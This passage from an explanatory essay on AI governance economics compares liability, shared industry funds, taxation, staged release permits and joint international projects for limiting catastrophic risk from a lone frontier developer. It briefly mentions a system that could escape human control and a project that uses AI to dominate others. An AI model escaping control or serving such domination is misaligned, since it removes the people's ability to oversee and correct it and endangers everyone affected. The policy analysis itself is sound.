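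Weil also concedes that large awards would give companies a reason to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. A developer might block the outputs that get it sued without fixing the underlying fault. He would therefore base the award on how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A court would need good evidence about both, and the earlier sections suggest that hardly any exists.

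American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not occurred. Victims of AI accidents would usually have to prove negligence, and a company is not negligent merely because it built or released the system. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already fall under strict liability. He prefers legislation to waiting for judges, because a court cannot announce its policy before a case arrives, and if AI advanced very fast, the first cases might come too late to influence anybody.

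If a lone developer had the only systems capable of causing a certain kind of accident, victims would know whom to sue.

### Making other firms share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the rest of the industry pay when the firm that caused a disaster cannot. Each of these firms would contribute according to its riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman bases the proposal on the American state funds through which insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

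The firm at fault loses no more than before, since it loses everything either way. The extra care comes from its competitors, who now have money at risk if it is careless. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on standards and audits.

For example, five firms worth $1 trillion each together have $5 trillion at stake in a $10 trillion disaster. If they could hold each other to the level of safety that is best for them as a group, each would leave a risk of 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a firm acting alone and 0.1 per cent for the planner.

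With only one firm, this benefit disappears because nobody else can contribute or inspect, and the risk goes back to 1 per cent. Adding a few small companies far behind the leader would hardly help. If they were worth $200 billion altogether, the fund could cover 12 per cent of the disaster instead of 10, and they would have little power over the leader. A legislature could go beyond Friedman's proposal and include the leader's chip suppliers and cloud providers, which have more money and can refuse to supply a careless customer.

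Friedman also considers helping the firm at fault before its money runs out, for instance if it is close to a safety breakthrough or a foreign competitor might buy its assets. Such help would be very tempting when the firm is the only advanced developer. But if its owners expected help, they would have less to lose from a disaster, and φ would fall.

### Why taxes may fail where permission works

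Lawsuits and insurance work only if the firm can pay. A regulator who controls releases doesn't depend on that, which is one reason Guerreiro and colleagues prefer requiring permission to taxation. In their model, a single developer sells a system to N households. As a monopolist, it charges users everything the system is worth to them. But it suffers no more from the harm than one household does, so its share of the total harm, φ, is at most 1/(N + 1).

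The developer can first test the system by releasing it to a limited number of users. The planner wants fewer test users than the developer does, because each one adds to the harm everyone else suffers. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, the best size for a test rises with the square of its benefit-to-cost ratio. A developer whose ratio is three times the planner's will then test the system on nine times as many people, unless a smaller test is already sure to give an answer.

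A tax on the harm that actually occurs would correct the developer's incentives if everyone agreed about the danger and the developer could pay. But suppose a system is worth $95 billion and might do $10 trillion of harm, a tenth of it to the developer. The regulator puts the chance of that harm at 1 per cent, so the expected harm is $100 billion and the system should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. Even if the tax makes it bear all the harm, it expects to lose only $10 billion, so it releases the system.

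The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the $90 billion of harm that the regulator expects others to suffer. The developer would still release the system, because it expects its own loss to be $1 billion, while the regulator expects that loss to be $10 billion. A tax of $99 billion would prevent the release.

However, a developer that shared the regulator's view would need to pay only $90 billion. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, they would all claim to share its view and pay the lower tax. If it charged everyone $99 billion, a developer that really did share its view would hold back systems worth between $100 billion and $109 billion, which the world would be better off having.

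This error is small in the example and shrinks as φ falls, because it comes only from the part of the harm that the developer bears. Under an advance tax, the developer also chooses the wrong size for the test. An optimistic developer expects a good result, so it overvalues the test and runs it on too many people. To correct that, the regulator would also need to know what the developer believes.

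Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits full release or caps the number of test users. After the test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. A developer more optimistic than the regulator wants a larger test, so it runs the largest one allowed. In the model, the rule gives the same result as the planner's choice, even when the developer could not pay for the damage.

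The rule depends on being able to undo a release. If nobody can undo it, the rule reduces to a single decision to permit or forbid the release. The model also assumes that a small test poses only a small danger, which may not be true of a system that could escape human control.

Guerreiro and colleagues mention that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted limited trials of new products since Britain's regulator introduced them in 2015. They also cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks. This shows that a developer may voluntarily run a limited test, but the planner might have preferred a smaller one.

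Not everyone prefers requiring permission to imposing liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the event works better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them and can pay for the harm. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, that developer does not meet the last condition, however well informed it is.

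A lone developer may also sell the same model to schools, hospitals and social media companies, where it does different amounts of harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that spreads through many sectors while society learns about its dangers. Their example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They conclude that regulating every sector alike helps but is generally not enough.

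Suppose two uses of a model each earn $10 billion, but the first does $2 billion of harm to outsiders and the second does $15 billion. A single tax high enough to stop the second use also stops the first, which earns more than the harm it does. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with restrictions on particular sectors. This would help with misuse, but not with a system that is dangerous wherever anyone runs it.

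### Bringing in more of the people at risk

None of these measures works well when the lone developer is a state. Other countries can instead join the project. If the members decide together and weigh all their losses, the project's φ is the sum of their shares. The table shows the effect on the faster curve in the baseline example of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

| Members' share of the harm | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus the world's expected loss |
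|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $37 billion | 0.25% | $287 billion |
| 20% | $53 billion | 0.05% | $103 billion |
| 50% | $62 billion | 0.02% | $82 billion |
| 100% | $69 billion | 0.01% | $79 billion |

Most of the gain comes from the first few members. Going from 4 to 20 per cent saves the world $184 billion of the $208 billion that full membership would save. On the slower risk curve, the same step achieves about four-fifths of the possible saving. The United States and China together have about 21 per cent of the world's population, so a joint project between just the two would be roughly in the second row, if each government fully weighed its own people's losses.

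Adding members helps only if the membership counts harm to people's lives and property as well as lost profits. Suppose twenty companies own a project worth $1 trillion, and each considers only its own investment. Together they can lose $1 trillion, the same as a single owner, so φ is 1 per cent and the remaining risk is 1 per cent.

The members also need a say in decisions. If one state with a 4 per cent share controls the project, that state won't count the others' losses. The others could still improve safety by helping to pay for it. If they covered four-fifths of the safety bill, each dollar of safety would cost the controlling state only 20 cents, and it would reduce the risk to 0.05 per cent. But their money would not stop it from releasing a system that would stay dangerous however much was spent on safety.

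The project still doesn't count harm to people outside it. A project whose members bear half of a worldwide harm gives no weight to a harm that falls only on non-members. It might even threaten non-members more than a single country would, if its members used the system to dominate everyone else.

Future people cannot join, even if every country does, but the members could choose to give them some weight. Treating future people's losses as equal to the members' own would double the stake and halve the risk, and would cost about $7 billion more.

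### If the regulator gets it wrong

A regulator or a joint project may badly misjudge the size of the harm. For safety spending, overestimating the harm does less damage than underestimating it. In the baseline example, a regulator that overestimates the harm by a factor of ten makes the developer spend $92 billion instead of $69 billion, which leaves the world $14 billion worse off after allowing for the lower risk. Underestimating the harm by a factor of ten leaves the world $67 billion worse off.

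In decisions about release, overestimating the harm can cost more than underestimating it. Suppose a 1 per cent risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe remains however much the developer spends on safety. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so any system worth more than that should be released. A regulator that overestimates the harm tenfold would block systems worth up to $10 trillion, which could cost the world nearly $9 trillion. One that underestimates it tenfold would allow systems worth as little as $0.1 trillion, at an average cost of no more than $0.9 trillion.

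Tan still thinks it is wise to err towards caution, because the world can recover from a delay but not from global ruin. This argument is strong when the regulator can correct its mistake within a year or two, since most of the blocked system's value would arrive after that anyway. It is weaker for people who would die during the delay and whom the system could have saved. It doesn't apply to a ban that nobody ever reviews.

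National regulators may also ignore harm to foreigners. Guerreiro and colleagues model a planner who counts only the households of one country, and they say that harm across borders calls for international cooperation. When a catastrophe kills people everywhere, even an American regulator that perfectly represented every American would reduce the risk only to the 0.25 per cent in the first row of the table above.

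A US regulator might not represent even Americans well. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms can shape regulation to suit themselves, and Friedman points out that AI companies usually have more expertise and money than the officials who oversee them. Both problems are probably worse with a lone developer, because the regulator can't compare its tests and claims with another firm's.

A long enough delay can also restart the race. Tan expects a developer to release an unsafe system rather than lose everything if it sees its rival close to success. If the company with the two-year lead had to spend three years testing while foreign rivals were free to continue, the rivals would overtake it before it could release anything.
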